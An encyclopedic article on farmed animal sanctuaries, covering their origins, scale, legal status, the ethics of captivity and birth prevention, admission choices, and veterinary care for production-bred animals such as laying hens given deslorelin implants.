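# Farmed animal sanctuaries: care, control and captivity after exploitation

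## What a farmed animal sanctuary is

A farmed animal sanctuary is a place that gives lifelong care to animals of farmed species, such as cows, pigs, sheep and chickens, and does not raise them for sale, slaughter or production. The animals who live there are its residents. Their keepers are the people or organisations with the power to decide how they live.

The first resident of the first farmed animal sanctuary was a sheep called Hilda. In August 1986 two American activists, Gene Baur and Lorri Houston, found her alive on a pile of carcasses behind a Pennsylvania stockyard, a place that holds animals before slaughter. She was too sick to walk. They took her to a vet, expecting to have to put her down, according to Heather Rosenfeld's *Winging It* (2019), a dissertation on chicken sanctuaries. Twenty minutes into treatment she was moving about and eating, so they kept her, named her and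 housed her in the backyard of a rowhouse in Delaware. Later they moved their animals to Pennsylvania and then to New York State, where they kept each species separately in old barns. They used her story in a campaign against the slaughter of animals too ill to stand. She died in her sleep after eleven years, according to *Farm sanctuaries*, a 2026 article by the American advocacy group Humane World for Animals. Her life was far better than it would have been without the rescue, but her keepers made all the major decisions about it and she had no say in them.

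Sanctuaries often look like farms, with barns and fenced pasture. Many are in farming country because hay and large-animal vets are available there and zoning rules let people keep cows. But while farmers keep animals only as long as they make money, which for most farmed animals means weeks or months, sanctuaries keep them until they die and cover the loss with donations.

Sanctuaries have some uncomfortable similarities to zoos. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka describe them in *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries* (2015), the most developed political account of sanctuaries. Visitors to both look at confined animals, they point out, and staff at both call the animals "ambassadors" for others of their kind. Sanctuaries answer that they do not capture animals in the wild, split up families for breeding programmes or kill unwanted young. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept these differences but doubt that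 a child on a day trip would notice them.

A pet shelter is meant to house homeless animals briefly, until someone adopts them, whereas a farmed animal sanctuary promises a home for life, usually on its own land. The distinction isn't strict, since Farm Sanctuary, which Baur and Houston founded, also lists an adoption network for farm animals on its home page, *We Envision a World Where Sanctuary Replaces Exploitation*. A wildlife rehabilitation centre treats injured wild animals and releases those that recover, but a broiler chicken, bred over many generations for fast growth, cannot be released. Other kinds of animal that cannot go home also have sanctuaries. Elan Abrell's *Introduction* (2017) lists sanctuaries for elephants and big cats, primates retired from laboratories, carriage and racing horses, and cats and dogs that no household can take.

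### Origin and growth

Baur and Houston set out to investigate stockyards and slaughterhouses, not to house animals, and the name Farm Sanctuary at first described a symbolic refuge created by exposing cruelty. They began rescuing animals because they kept finding live ones among the dead. Rosenfeld writes that much of their early hands-on work consisted of getting vets to euthanize "downed" cows, animals who could no longer stand. The owners had a financial reason to refuse, since insurance would probably pay out if a cow died on her own and a slaughterhouse might buy her if she lived.

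Baur raised funds by selling vegetarian hot dogs at Grateful Dead concerts, where many of the people he met thought that rescuing farm animals made little sense. The organisation eventually settled at Watkins Glen in New York State, which is why accounts of the movement usually begin there. Farm Sanctuary and most other sources date its founding to 1986, but Rosenfeld gives 1987.

Others copied the barns, the tours and the campaigning, often after an internship or a workshop at Watkins Glen. Karen Davis, a former intern, founded United Poultry Concerns for chickens and turkeys in 1990, although fellow activists advised against it, saying that people could not even be made to care about whales. Eastern Shore Sanctuary, now VINE in Vermont, followed in 2000, and Chicken Run Rescue in Minnesota in 2001. Rosenfeld mapped American sanctuaries that take chickens and found that their founding dates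 clustered in the 1990s and the 2010s. A newer form, the microsanctuary, may be a flat or a suburban house with fewer than twenty animals, sometimes a single hen. Microsanctuaries have had their own network since 2014.

It is hard to say how many sanctuaries exist now. In 2015, Donaldson and Kymlicka counted at least 50 "public" sanctuaries in the United States and several in Canada, meaning those that seek an audience through visits, volunteering or campaigns, whoever funds them. The newest figure, from Farm Sanctuary's *Over 100 Animal Sanctuaries Worldwide to Unite for Sanctuary Day*, an announcement for April 2026, is a vague "hundreds" worldwide. Faunalytics' *A Farm Sanctuary Tour's Effects On Intentions And Diet Change* puts hundreds in the United States alone. For Spain, National Geographic's *In Spain, sanctuaries give forever homes to rescued farmed animals* quotes a local rescuer's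 estimate of 30 to 40.

The firmer figures available don't count farmed animal sanctuaries specifically. About 36 organisations with farm animals are accredited by the Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries, whose welfare standards many small places cannot afford to meet. The Open Sanctuary Project, a free online library of care guides, reported in December 2025 that more than 1,191 organisations in at least 46 countries use its material, but that total includes rescues and advocacy groups as well as sanctuaries. The two figures differ largely because they use different definitions. New Roots Institute's *The Importance of Farmed Animal Sanctuaries* notes that the United States has no national legal definition of an animal sanctuary, so almost anyone can use the name. In wildlife tourism, where the name earns money, *The 'Sanctuary Gap'*, a 2025 research review, says there are probably thousands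 of fake sanctuaries worldwide. For genuine farmed animal sanctuaries, the evidence supports only a rough estimate of several hundred.

### Scale

Nobody seems to have counted the residents either. Both Humane World for Animals and Donaldson and Kymlicka speak of "thousands". If we generously assume there are 100,000, they would fill about a thousand sanctuaries the size of Yesahcan in Florida, which has nearly 100 animals. People slaughter about 97.6 billion land animals for food each year, or about 3,100 a second. That would mean roughly one sanctuary resident for every million animals killed in a year. If there are only 10,000 residents, the ratio is closer to one per ten million.

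More land would make little difference. Farm Sanctuary keeps more than 400 animals on 275 acres in New York and about 100 on 39 acres in California. Even at the tighter Californian density, the animals slaughtered in one year would need 38 billion acres, slightly more than all the land on Earth. This estimate is crude, since most of those animals are chickens, which need less room than cows, but no plausible correction would make rescue a remedy for farming. Baur has said as much: "You help who you can." Keepers who hope to affect the other 97.6 billion animals have to change what people eat and what the law allows, which is why sanctuaries do so much campaigning.

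### What sanctuaries commit themselves to

There is no founding charter and no central body. Donaldson and Kymlicka nevertheless found much the same six commitments in one mission statement after another:

1. Duty of care. The sanctuary offers a safe place to heal, and the residents' needs and safety come first.
2. Species-typical flourishing. Residents can do what is natural for their kind. Pigs root and build nests, and chickens scratch and bathe in dust.
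3. Individuality. Keepers treat each resident as a personality with her own needs and friendships.
4. Non-exploitation. Keepers do not use residents, sell them or trade in them.
5. Non-perpetuation. Keepers prevent breeding and spend their money on animals who already exist.
6. Awareness and advocacy. The sanctuary teaches the public what farming does to animals, with the residents as ambassadors.

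Mission statements show what an organisation professes, and Donaldson and Kymlicka call their analysis very preliminary. They drew on websites, a small literature and visits to sanctuaries in their own region. The six commitments also conflict with one another. A keeper who puts safety first will shut the hens in at night, while one who cares more about natural behaviour may let them roost in the trees. The fifth commitment rules out raising young, which is about as typical of a species as any behaviour.

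From this material Donaldson and Kymlicka build two models. The refuge and advocacy model describes the standard sanctuary, which keeps animals safe and uses their stories to change visitors' minds. It tends to look like the farm in a children's book. A founder or family starts it, volunteers and then paid staff join, and it eventually becomes a registered charity with a board. Staff show visitors a battery cage or a gestation crate (the narrow stall that confines a pregnant sow), introduce them to a pig, and encourage them to stop eating animals. In the intentional community model, which Donaldson and Kymlicka prefer, the residents are members who help shape how the place is run. They borrow the idea from villages where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together as neighbours, with no division into staff and patients. They call both models "analytic constructs", tools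 for thinking about sanctuary practice. No actual sanctuary fits either model exactly, and those they visited fell at various points in between.

### Property in law

A cow who arrives at a sanctuary is usually no longer treated as a commodity, but she is still legally property, now with a different owner. The Animal Legal Defense Fund explains in *How Animals Differ from Other Types of "Property" Under the Law* that American law still lets owners buy, sell, breed and kill animals for profit.

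Ownership is very convenient for the keeper, who can have a ram castrated, choose a goat's medicines, send a pig to another sanctuary, keep visitors out, or have a suffering old hen euthanized without the agreement of a court or a guardian. It also protects the residents against other people, since a farmer who has signed a cow over cannot simply take her back.

All fifty states have felony laws against animal cruelty. Basic care laws require whoever is responsible for an animal, owner or not, to provide necessities such as food, water, shelter and veterinary aid, although these laws typically exempt certain industries and practices. Nearly every state will also enforce a trust that sets money aside for an animal's upkeep. These rules set a minimum standard for a resident's treatment, but they give her no say in where she lives or with whom. Her legal status doesn't forbid her sale either.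 A keeper who never sells a resident is following the fourth commitment and, for a charity, whatever its own charter adds. The state may also still treat residents as farm stock. Stephanie Eccles and Darren Chang note in *The Inescapable Harms of Animal Agriculture* that it can order a sanctuary's birds killed in an avian flu outbreak.

### Captivity and paternalism

The philosopher Lori Gruen, in the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity*, defines captivity as a condition in which a normally functioning adult is confined and controlled, and relies on those in control for her basic needs. All three conditions must be met, so a cat who depends on a farmer for food but comes and goes as she likes is at most a doubtful case. Gruen specifies a "normally functioning adult" to exclude young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who would have to rely on others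 wherever they lived.

Sanctuary residents fit Gruen's definition of captivity. Rosenfeld describes an afternoon at Heartland Farm Sanctuary in Wisconsin with Jaime, a rooster rescued from a cockfighting ring. Jaime lived in a crate inside a shed of younger roosters. Volunteers brought him food and water, put treats in and around the crate so that the birds would eat near one another, and opened the door to see whether they would fight. They fought within seconds, and Rosenfeld put Jaime back. The purpose was kind, since many people consider fighting birds beyond rehabilitation and kill them, but Jaime was still captive in each of Gruen's three respects.

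Gruen's usage suggests that sanctuary residents can be captives even if they are not "normally functioning". Breeders have given many residents bodies that fail without constant care, but Gruen counts pets as captives, and also zoo-born wild animals who would die if released. An animal's inability to survive outside may only mean that nobody can now set her free. Gruen's definition does not by itself make captivity wrong, but she argues that keeping animals under captive control is ethically problematic even when they do not suffer, because it denies them the freedom to act on their own choices. She calls the claim that captivity is for an animal's own good contentious, and says that its truth depends largely on the animal and the context.

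The phrase "for an animal's own good" signals paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own benefit. At Greyton Farm Animal Sanctuary in South Africa, a sheep developed skin cancer on her ear, and the keepers had a vet remove the ear. The vet had never seen the disease in a sheep, because farmed sheep do not live long enough to get it. A sheep cannot consent to an operation because she cannot understand what it is for, and a responsible keeper goes ahead even if she struggles. Few people would object to this kind of paternalism.

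But keepers also impose many things for somebody else's benefit. Jaime's crate protected the younger roosters at least as much as it protected him. Sterilising a healthy ewe leaves room for animals who are still on farms, and tours serve the campaign. Calling all of this paternalism would be too generous, because the keeper cannot honestly say that it is all for the animal's own good. Keepers can easily confuse these motives, which is one reason Donaldson and Kymlicka compare sanctuaries with what the sociologist Erving Goffman called total institutions, places such as asylums where people live cut off from society under one administered routine. Some keepers are franker about this than their critics. Miriam Jones, who co-founded VINE, lists fences, enforced routines, forced sterilisation and force-feeding among the things sanctuaries do to residents, and says that she and her colleagues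 routinely make decisions they ought to find "extremely problematic".

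## Who is admitted and why births are prevented

Sanctuaries turn down most requests to take in animals. In 2025 people contacted Farm Sanctuary 925 times about more than 13,000 animals, according to its *Uniting Our Sanctuary Movement*. Its two sites hold about 500. It received 2,225 requests covering more than 14,000 animals in 2023 and 2024 combined, so the yearly number of animals has nearly doubled even though the number of requests has fallen. Staff find homes elsewhere for some of them, but other sanctuaries are short of room too. A well-known local sanctuary may get two or more requests a day in late spring and early summer, according to The Open Sanctuary Project.

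Sanctuaries often reach other limits before they run out of land. The Open Sanctuary Project (2019) advises keepers to count staff hours, since a competent person should check every resident daily, and money, since some residents live into their twenties. New arrivals need a quarantine area. Zoning rules may cap the number of animals, and a sanctuary in wildfire country needs enough trailers, its own or borrowed, to evacuate every resident. Keepers may also need to leave a stall empty, because animals who have lived together happily for years sometimes stop getting along and have to be separated. The Project suggests a sign explaining this to visitors, who may otherwise assume that the sanctuary can take another animal.

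### Choosing whom to take

The simplest policy is to take animals from the neighbourhood. Some keepers specialise in one species, because they like pigs or know a lot about chickens. VINE, in Vermont's dairy country, concentrates on dairy cows because it campaigns for the state to give up dairying. Sanctuaries that depend on visitors may want animals of every farmed species, which Donaldson and Kymlicka call the "Noah's Ark model". A keeper following this model might turn away a fifth sheep and accept a first turkey, even if the sheep is in more danger.

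Visitors also complicate the choice between admitting sick and healthy animals. A hen from an industrial breed shows people what farming has done to her body, but she will need treatment for the rest of her life. A hen from an older, hardier breed has a better chance of a good life but makes a weaker exhibit. Donaldson and Kymlicka would disregard an animal's value as an exhibit and ask who would thrive at the sanctuary, and whether the newcomer would crowd the residents or break up their friendships. The Pig Preserve in Tennessee, where about a hundred pigs roam a hundred acres of mixed natural land, favors younger and healthier pigs for this reason.

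VINE once admitted new animals to solve a problem among its residents. It had taken in many former fighting roosters, and as their numbers grew the yard began to feel "like a prison yard", in the words of co-founder pattrice jones. The staff suspected that there were too many males, so they brought in 90 hens. The atmosphere changed almost overnight, partly because the hens preferred the less violent roosters. *Animal Agency in Community* (Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox, 2020) reports this story, drawing on four days that eight researchers spent at VINE. Although it is the staff's own account, it shows that the right newcomers can improve life for the animals already there.

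When sanctuaries choose animals who will thrive, the worst-off may have nowhere to go. If every sanctuary followed the Pig Preserve, nobody would take a lame old sow. But if they all took the sickest animals instead, each resident would need more staff time and there would be fewer places overall. When hospitals can't treat everyone, they use triage, ranking patients by agreed rules. The philosopher Angela Martin argues in *Decision-making under non-ideal circumstances* that some animal shelters are so short of money, space, medicine, time and staff that they need triage rules too, including rules for admission. Her argument seems to apply equally to sanctuaries.

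Keepers use checklists rather than rules to decide which animals to admit. One of the more detailed is The Open Sanctuary Project's *25 Questions To Help Guide Responsible Intake Decisions At Your Animal Sanctuary*. It covers whether the animal is starving or about to be killed, whether her owner would breed her, whether anyone else could take her, and whether her arrival would leave a current resident without experienced care. The checklist has no scoring system, and the Project says that no ratio of yes to no answers settles a case.

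Sanctuaries refuse some animals on principle. Many keepers will not pay for an animal because the money may help the seller raise another. The Open Sanctuary Project generally agrees, though it doesn't condemn a sanctuary that pays in a hard case. Edgar's Mission, an Australian sanctuary, refuses pets whose owners want to give them up. It argues that a pet may take the place of an abandoned animal who has nobody looking out for her, and it helps the owner find the pet another home instead. But the pet needs somewhere to live, however badly her owner has behaved.

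### How keepers prevent births

Nearly every sanctuary prevents the animals it admits from breeding. The Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries (GFAS) requires this for accreditation. Its *Standards for Ruminant Sanctuaries* (2023), which cover animals such as cows, sheep and goats, prohibit sanctuaries from intentionally breeding animals in lifetime care and require a contraception programme. The only exception, set out in GFAS's *Breeding of Animals in Captivity* (2023), is for threatened wildlife that a sanctuary has definite plans to release, so it does not apply to farmed animals such as pigs. Almost all unaccredited sanctuaries follow the same rule.

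To prevent births among mammals, keepers mostly castrate the males, because castration is usually a much smaller operation than spaying. The Open Sanctuary Project's *Why Residents Shouldn’t Breed At A Farmed Animal Sanctuary* recommends neutering every male mammal on arrival, or as soon as a vet thinks he is old and healthy enough. A vet can remove the testicles, use a clamp called a Burdizzo to crush the cords that supply them, or cut off their blood with a tight rubber ring. All three methods are permanent. Alberta Farm Animal Care's *Castration of Cattle and Pigs* also describes a vaccine against the hormone that drives the testicles. The vaccine's effect fades without boosters.

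The Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries does not accept castration by clamping, ringing or chemical injection where it causes prolonged pain without an anaesthetic or painkillers. The Canadian Veterinary Medical Association states in *Castration of Cattle, Sheep, and Goats* (2024) that all methods cause both acute and chronic pain, and recommends castrating animals as young as possible. But the University of Minnesota (2018) advises waiting until a lamb or kid is five or six months old if he will be a long-term pet, so that his penis and urethra can grow. Farmers usually castrate lambs in the first week and seldom keep them long enough for this to matter. A sanctuary that waits may have to keep a fertile young male away from the females.

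Goats are at extra risk because they are very sensitive to pain and to lidocaine, the usual local anaesthetic. The University of Minnesota sets the limit at four milligrams per kilo of body weight. For a ten-kilo kid, that is two millilitres of the standard solution, which leaves little room for error.

Among farmed animals, female pigs have the most to gain from spaying. Uterine tumours are the biggest cause of death in unspayed sows, usually showing between the ages of four and six, and The Open Sanctuary Project (2018) says that unspayed sows typically live half as long as spayed ones. That estimate may rest more on rescuers' experience than on controlled studies, but the cancer risk alone is a good reason to operate. Removing only the ovaries is quicker, but the uterus may still develop cancer years later, so removing both is safer in the long run. With either operation, the wound can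 herniate, a rare reaction to the anaesthetic can kill, and the sow needs at least ten days apart from other pigs, who may attack her because she smells different. Male pigs can start mating at two months and may stay fertile for up to a month after castration. In small breeds, castration can open a gap through which the gut slips into the scrotum.

If a vet advises against surgery, the keeper has to separate the sexes. This is reversible and does no physical harm, but it needs more fencing and a second group of companions, and it may last a lifetime. Some birds need to be separated anyway. Breeders have given industrial turkeys thin skin because people prefer to eat it that way, and a male can shred a female's back when he mounts her.

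The Open Sanctuary Project advises against routine sterilisation of birds because the operation is too dangerous. Instead, keepers collect the eggs every day, before an embryo can develop, or swap them for dummies so that a broody bird has something to sit on. Hormone implants can temporarily stop a hen laying, but they sometimes fail. Egg collection does not alter the bird's body and a keeper can stop it at any time, but it only works if the keeper finds the eggs. Partly for this reason, the Project recommends keeping birds inside a secure yard, so preventing births also limits where hens can go.

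No method of preventing conception helps when an animal arrives pregnant. The Project recommends testing new females, and notes that some sanctuaries end early pregnancies with a drug that induces miscarriage, although it works less well in sheep. Others let the birth go ahead. The Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries' standards then require that the mother get any care the vet thinks necessary, and allow staff to take her young away for hand-rearing only if a life is at risk. Most sanctuaries that ban breeding will therefore still have occasional births.

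### What a birth costs

The usual argument for the ban is that animals born at a sanctuary take places that outside animals could have. Rikki's Refuge in Virginia admits an animal only when a resident dies or is adopted, or when there is new housing. Suppose a similar sanctuary has 200 places, all full, and residents stay for ten years on average. About 20 places come free each year. If the ewes have 15 lambs one spring, only five of those places are left for animals from outside. If this happens every year, animals born at the sanctuary will eventually fill 150 of the 200 places.

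The example is simplified. A lamb does not take a pig's stall, and a sheep turned away by one sanctuary may find room at another. But if the second sanctuary is also nearly full, she takes a place that another animal needed. Lambs might also attract enough visitors and donations to pay for extra places. Keepers who oppose breeding would reply that breeding young animals to attract visitors is much like what a petting zoo does.

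If the same sanctuary has no births and no admissions, and a tenth of the residents die each year, its population falls from 200 to 180 after one year, about 70 after ten and about 24 after twenty. Longer lives would only slow the decline to zero. A sanctuary that prevents every birth therefore lasts only while farms or other owners keep supplying animals who need a home. Some advocates would be content with that because they think domesticated animals should cease to exist, but Donaldson and Kymlicka found that most mission statements don't call for this and that many celebrate a life shared by several generations.

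A sanctuary could allow a few births a year, rather than 15 or none. Two births a year would take two of the 20 free places, and in the long run about one resident in ten would have been born there. The space argument therefore supports a strict limit more clearly than a total ban. A keeper can still defend the ban by saying that even two refused animals are too many. This is a serious position, because a refused sheep may well go to slaughter, whereas a lamb who is never conceived loses nothing. But the keeper must also show that the residents lose nothing important by being kept from breeding.

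### The refugee-camp comparison

Besides saving space, preventing births spares residents the risks of pregnancy. Many have already been through several forced pregnancies on farms, and their young would inherit bodies bred to grow or lay too fast. Many keepers also object to breeding itself because it suggests that animals exist for people to enjoy. Chickens are a particular problem because about half of all chicks are male, and sanctuaries already turn away large numbers of roosters. Small closed flocks also risk inbreeding, and intact males fight.

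Donaldson and Kymlicka accept the health argument wherever it applies. They deny that it justifies a total ban, because many residents strongly want to mate and raise young and could do so without much risk. For these animals, the keeper's remaining argument is that the space is needed for others. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that nobody would sterilise people in a refugee camp or a homeless shelter to keep places free, however many were waiting.

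The same article later says that a refugee camp is the wrong model for a sanctuary, because refugees expect to leave and residents do not. This difference doesn't refute the comparison, but it supports arguments both for and against allowing births. Residents have a stronger claim than refugees to some kind of family life where they are, since they will never have one anywhere else. But a lamb born at a sanctuary takes up a place there for life, whereas a baby born in a camp leaves with her parents when the emergency ends.

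A more damaging difference is that refugees can plan their families. Aid workers can explain the shortage, offer contraception and let each couple decide. A ewe cannot decide to stop after one lamb. If her keeper does nothing, the flock will grow until there is not enough room or food, and Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that this would benefit nobody. Because sheep, unlike refugees, need someone else to limit their births, the comparison cannot show that imposing a limit is wrong in itself.

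The comparison with sterilising refugees works better against some methods of preventing births than others. Much of the horror of sterilising refugees comes from surgeons operating on people against their will. Shelters that house men and women separately provoke no such horror, though they would if the separation lasted for life. By this standard, it is hard to defend castrating a healthy ram just to save space, but much easier to defend collecting a duck's eggs.

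The comparison also assumes that a ram has something like a refugee's right to an intact body. Most people who eat meat would deny this, but it is harder for sanctuary keepers to do so, because many of them condemn farmers for castrating animals. In *Two Farm Animal Sanctuary Models and Their Potential to Provide Justice*, Gieseke (2020) describes the philosopher Tom Regan's view that farmed animals have rights, including a right to bodily integrity, and lists castration among the farm practices that violate it. A keeper who agrees with Regan needs a better reason to castrate a ram than a shortage of stalls. It may be enough that he would otherwise injure other residents or have to live alone. The case for spaying a sow is certainly strong enough, because she would probably choose the operation if she could understand the risks of having it and of going without.

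### Sex, young and company

The word "reproduction" is misleading here because it covers several things that an animal might want. Donaldson and Kymlicka distinguish sexual pleasure, caring for young and belonging to a community of several generations, none of which strictly requires an animal to bear her own young. Methods of preventing births affect these interests very differently. A hen whose keeper collects her eggs can still mate but never raises a chick, while a castrated ram loses most of his interest in sex but can still live among lambs.

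Neutered animals may gain something that partly makes up for the loss of sex. Donaldson and Kymlicka cite Julie Ann Smith, a writer on rabbits, who argues that unneutered rabbits spend so much time marking, competing, mating and giving birth that they have little left for anything else. Neutered rabbits, she says, get on better and do more. This may well be true of other species whose males fight, although the argument suits keepers, which is a reason to be wary of it. Keepers could test it in part with vasectomy, which farmers already use on "teaser" rams. A vasectomised ram can mate without fathering lambs, but he keeps his hormones and so presumably his temper, and he would still be a danger to a frail ewe.

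Bearing young is probably the weakest of these interests. A ewe may want to mate, and she may become devoted to her lamb once it is born, but there is little reason to think she wants the months of pregnancy in between. Those months also carry most of the medical risk.

Raising young matters more, and admitting orphans gives some residents the chance to do it without births. After the researchers left VINE, an elderly cow called Autumn adopted a calf named Gemini. Autumn had lost nine calves of her own at a dairy farm, according to Blattner and colleagues. Another cow, Coco, used to look after calves who arrived without their families. Orphans from farms are themselves rescued animals, so a sanctuary can have old and young residents together without breeding any or taking places from rescued animals. Admissions cannot fully replace births, because a keeper cannot count on an orphan arriving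 when a cow wants one, or on the cow accepting him. The supply of orphans also depends on farms continuing to separate calves from their mothers.

### VINE's exception for nesting birds

VINE sterilises mammals only as a last resort, when a male keeps mounting others and endangers them. Most of its males arrive already neutered or partly neutered. It makes a more unusual exception for birds, some of which are determined to hide their nests, inside the sanctuary or beyond its boundary. If such a bird also shows that she can raise chicks safely, the staff let her do so.

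The Open Sanctuary Project describes almost the same event as a failure. A hen free to roam the property disappears, everyone searches for her, and she eventually returns with chicks. The Project considers this irresponsible because a sitting hen is easy prey and a few clutches can make a flock unmanageable. VINE accepts some of that risk because it takes the hen's hiding as evidence of what she wants.

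Repeatedly laying eggs where nobody can find them is fairly good evidence that a bird wants chicks, because it is difficult and she persists although people make it harder. But instinct could produce much of the same behaviour without any wish for chicks, and the test favours birds who are agile and good at hiding. A heavy broiler hen might want to brood just as much and never get the chance. VINE also could not easily extend the policy to sheep or cows, since a ewe among castrated rams has no way of showing that she wants a lamb. Blattner and colleagues suggest that residents might have more control over their family lives if people stopped farming animals, because other animals would no longer be waiting for every place.

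Donaldson and Kymlicka describe a private sanctuary near Kingston, Ontario, that kept three turkeys of a hardy old breed and removed their eggs. The turkeys could fly over the fences, and the two females began spending time with wild turkeys nearby. One of them built a nest outside the sanctuary, perhaps because nobody would take the eggs there, and later came back with a chick. Mother and chick stayed for a while, then left with the other female to join the wild flock. The male remained and attached himself to two mallard ducks.

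## Medical care for bodies bred for production

The turkeys near Kingston could fly over a fence because they came from an old breed. Commercial turkeys grow too heavy to fly. Breeders have selected farmed animals for output over many generations, and moving an animal to a sanctuary doesn't change the body it was bred to have. In *Interrogating Captive Freedom*, Abrell describes keepers who spend their days caring for animals with chronic diseases and injuries from industrial farming.

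Few of these animals grow old on farms. Farmers kill broilers, the chickens bred for meat, at about six weeks, turkeys at three to five months, and pigs at about six months, when a pig weighs around 130 kilos and is still growing. Most dairy cows are dead by five or six, although a cow can live to twenty. According to Rosenfeld's *Witnessing Pandora*, egg farms usually kill their hens at twelve to eighteen months, whereas a healthy chicken can live for eight years or more. Breeding has changed growth most in broilers. When researchers at the University of Alberta raised a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed, the 1957 birds weighed about 0.9 kilos at eight weeks and the 2005 birds about 4.2. Sanctuaries take in broilers of the newer type and try to keep them alive far beyond the age they were bred to reach.

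How much a keeper can undo depends on what drives the animal's production. A cow gives milk only after calving, so a sanctuary that prevents pregnancy also ends milk production, though she may keep the bad feet or damaged udder she arrived with. A sheep's fleece can be shorn. But a hen lays eggs whether or not she has mated, and a broiler chicken is hungry and grows fast from the day she hatches.

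### What laying does to a hen

Red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens, lay roughly 10 to 15 eggs a year, while modern hens lay 250 to 300, according to *Let Vets Save Pet Chickens*, an American petition. Donhardt (2020), in *Our Experiences with Suprelorin Implants for Rescued Layer Hens*, says modern hens lay 20 to 30 times as many as their wild ancestors. Both sources advocate for hens, but the figures for modern birds are sound. Eusemann, Patt and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Egg Production in the Etiology of Keel Bone Damage*, worked with a line that lays about 320 eggs a year.

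An eggshell contains about two grams of calcium, so a hen who lays 300 eggs a year uses about 600 grams, while her whole skeleton holds about 20. Most of the calcium comes from her food, but some comes from her bones. In some flocks, up to 97% of hens have a fractured keel, the ridge of the breastbone, and these fractures are probably painful.

Eusemann and colleagues tested whether laying causes keel fractures by giving some hens an implant that stopped them laying, some an implant of the hormone oestradiol, some both and some neither. They X-rayed the 200 hens at intervals up to the age of 62 weeks. The hens who did not lay had fewer fractures. The drop in oestradiol that comes with stopping laying cannot explain this, because extra oestradiol reduced the risk further in hens who weren't laying, so laying is the more likely cause. Hens from a high-laying line also broke their keels more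 often than hens from a related line that lays about 200 eggs a year.

The reproductive tract fails even more often. In *Pet Poultry Basics*, Logsdon (2025) names reproductive disease as the main reason people bring backyard chickens to her veterinary practice. An egg may get stuck, or the end of the tract may prolapse. The oviduct, the tube that carries the egg, may become infected, and tumours may grow there or on the ovary. In egg yolk peritonitis, yolk escapes into the abdomen and inflames it. Owners often mistake these conditions for a breathing problem because the swelling presses on the hen's air sacs.

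A surgeon can remove a hen's oviduct, which Logsdon says can work if she has no cancer and little scar tissue. Removing the ovary is too risky because the ovary lies next to a critical artery, according to The Open Sanctuary Project (2020). A hen without an oviduct may therefore keep releasing yolks into her abdomen. Many hens don't survive the operation or never fully recover, so there is no good equivalent of spaying a sow.

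Keepers can try to discourage laying instead. White's *Reproductive Healthcare for Hens at HEEFS*, written for supporters of a Canadian sanctuary, explains that long days activate a hen's reproductive hormones. Egg farmers add artificial light for this reason, and some sanctuaries limit it. But a sanctuary founder whom Rosenfeld calls Sue adjusted the hens' housing, diet and lighting and still lost hens to reproductive disease.

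### How the deslorelin implant works

Sue's vet then suggested deslorelin, a drug he was already using to shut down the ovaries of other birds. It is a synthetic version of gonadotropin-releasing hormone, which the brain normally releases in pulses. Each pulse makes the pituitary gland release two more hormones, which make the ovary ripen yolks and ovulate. The implant, about the size of a grain of rice, sits under the skin between the hen's shoulders and releases deslorelin continuously. Without gaps between pulses, the receptors in the pituitary stop responding and the ovary shuts down. Laying resumes when the drug runs out.

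Eusemann, Sharifi and colleagues (2018) report in *Influence of a Sustained Release Deslorelin Acetate Implant on Reproductive Physiology* that the manufacturer developed the deslorelin implant to chemically castrate male dogs. Rosenfeld describes it as a ferret drug, probably because the version sold in the United States is for ferrets with adrenal disease. In dogs, the 4.7 milligram implant lasts six months and the 9.4 milligram one lasts twelve, but the implant's duration in hens is much less predictable.

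Eusemann and colleagues implanted ten young hens who had just started laying and ten who had not yet started, and compared them with 20 untreated hens. They checked each bird's ovary by ultrasound every week. They fed the treated and untreated hens different dyes, which coloured the yolks black or red, to show which group had laid each egg. The only longer trial they cite is a 2012 conference abstract by Noonan, Johnson and de Matos, which gives few details.

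| Hens | Dose | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Already laying, 24 weeks old (Eusemann and colleagues) | 4.7 mg | From 8 weeks to at least 16 |
| Not yet laying, 15 weeks old (Eusemann and colleagues) | 4.7 mg | Five of ten became active between weeks 9 and 18; the other five had not by week 18 |
| Two years old (Noonan and co-authors) | 4.7 mg | Almost 26 weeks |
| Two years old (Noonan and co-authors) | 9.4 mg | 45.5 weeks |

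The higher-dose implant seems to last longer, but the hen's age may matter as much. The Open Sanctuary Project says keepers and researchers have reported implants lasting from two weeks to two years in chickens and related birds. A keeper therefore has to watch each hen for signs that the implant is wearing off, such as a reddening comb, more noise and a bigger appetite.

The implant had visible benefits in the German trial. Among the hens who had already been laying, four of the ten untreated birds broke their keels, while none of the treated birds did. All ten untreated birds developed sore feet, compared with two of the treated birds. The groups were small, and the untreated hens did not receive a dummy implant. The researchers killed all the birds when the oldest were 40 weeks old, so the trial cannot show whether implanted hens live longer.

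Keepers say that implants that stop ovulation help hens, which is plausible because a hen who isn't ovulating cannot get an egg stuck. But The Open Sanctuary Project knows of no long-term studies in chickens. Anecdotes are a poor substitute because some sanctuaries implant only the hens at greatest risk, while others implant every hen and may also give all their birds better care.

Implanted hens often moult heavily within weeks, and may be subdued and eat less for the first few months. Some keepers took this for depression, but those who favour implants attribute it to the moult, which is tiring but temporary. A few hens seem to react badly, the drug may worsen some tumours, and a very sick bird may not cope with its early effects. Other keepers object on principle that suppressing a hen's reproductive system is one more manipulation of her body. Advocates of the implant reply that she never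 chose to lay an egg nearly every day either. This is a good reply, because leaving her untreated leaves the effects of breeding in place, but whether a particular hen is better off with the drug depends on how she reacts to it.

Price often decides whether sanctuaries use implants. Rosenfeld heard of implants costing from $75 to several hundred dollars, and The Open Sanctuary Project gives a range from $90 to more than $600. A sanctuary that has 40 hens and replaces each implant every 90 days, as Eusemann and colleagues did, would spend about $14,400 a year even at $90 per implant. If the implants last six months, the annual cost is still $7,200.

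### Why the law treats a rescued hen as food

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes all chickens as food animals, even those kept as pets. Vets can normally give a food animal a drug in a way its label does not cover if no suitable approved drug exists and they tell the owner how long to keep the eggs or meat out of the food supply. Deslorelin is an exception because the FDA has only "indexed" it, a form of authorisation for drugs meant for minor species, and FDA's *The Ins and Outs of Extra-Label Drug Use in Animals* rules out off-label uses of indexed drugs. The label, FDA's *Suprelorin F (Deslorelin Acetate) 4.7 mg Implant*, restricts the product to ferrets and bars its use in food-producing animals.

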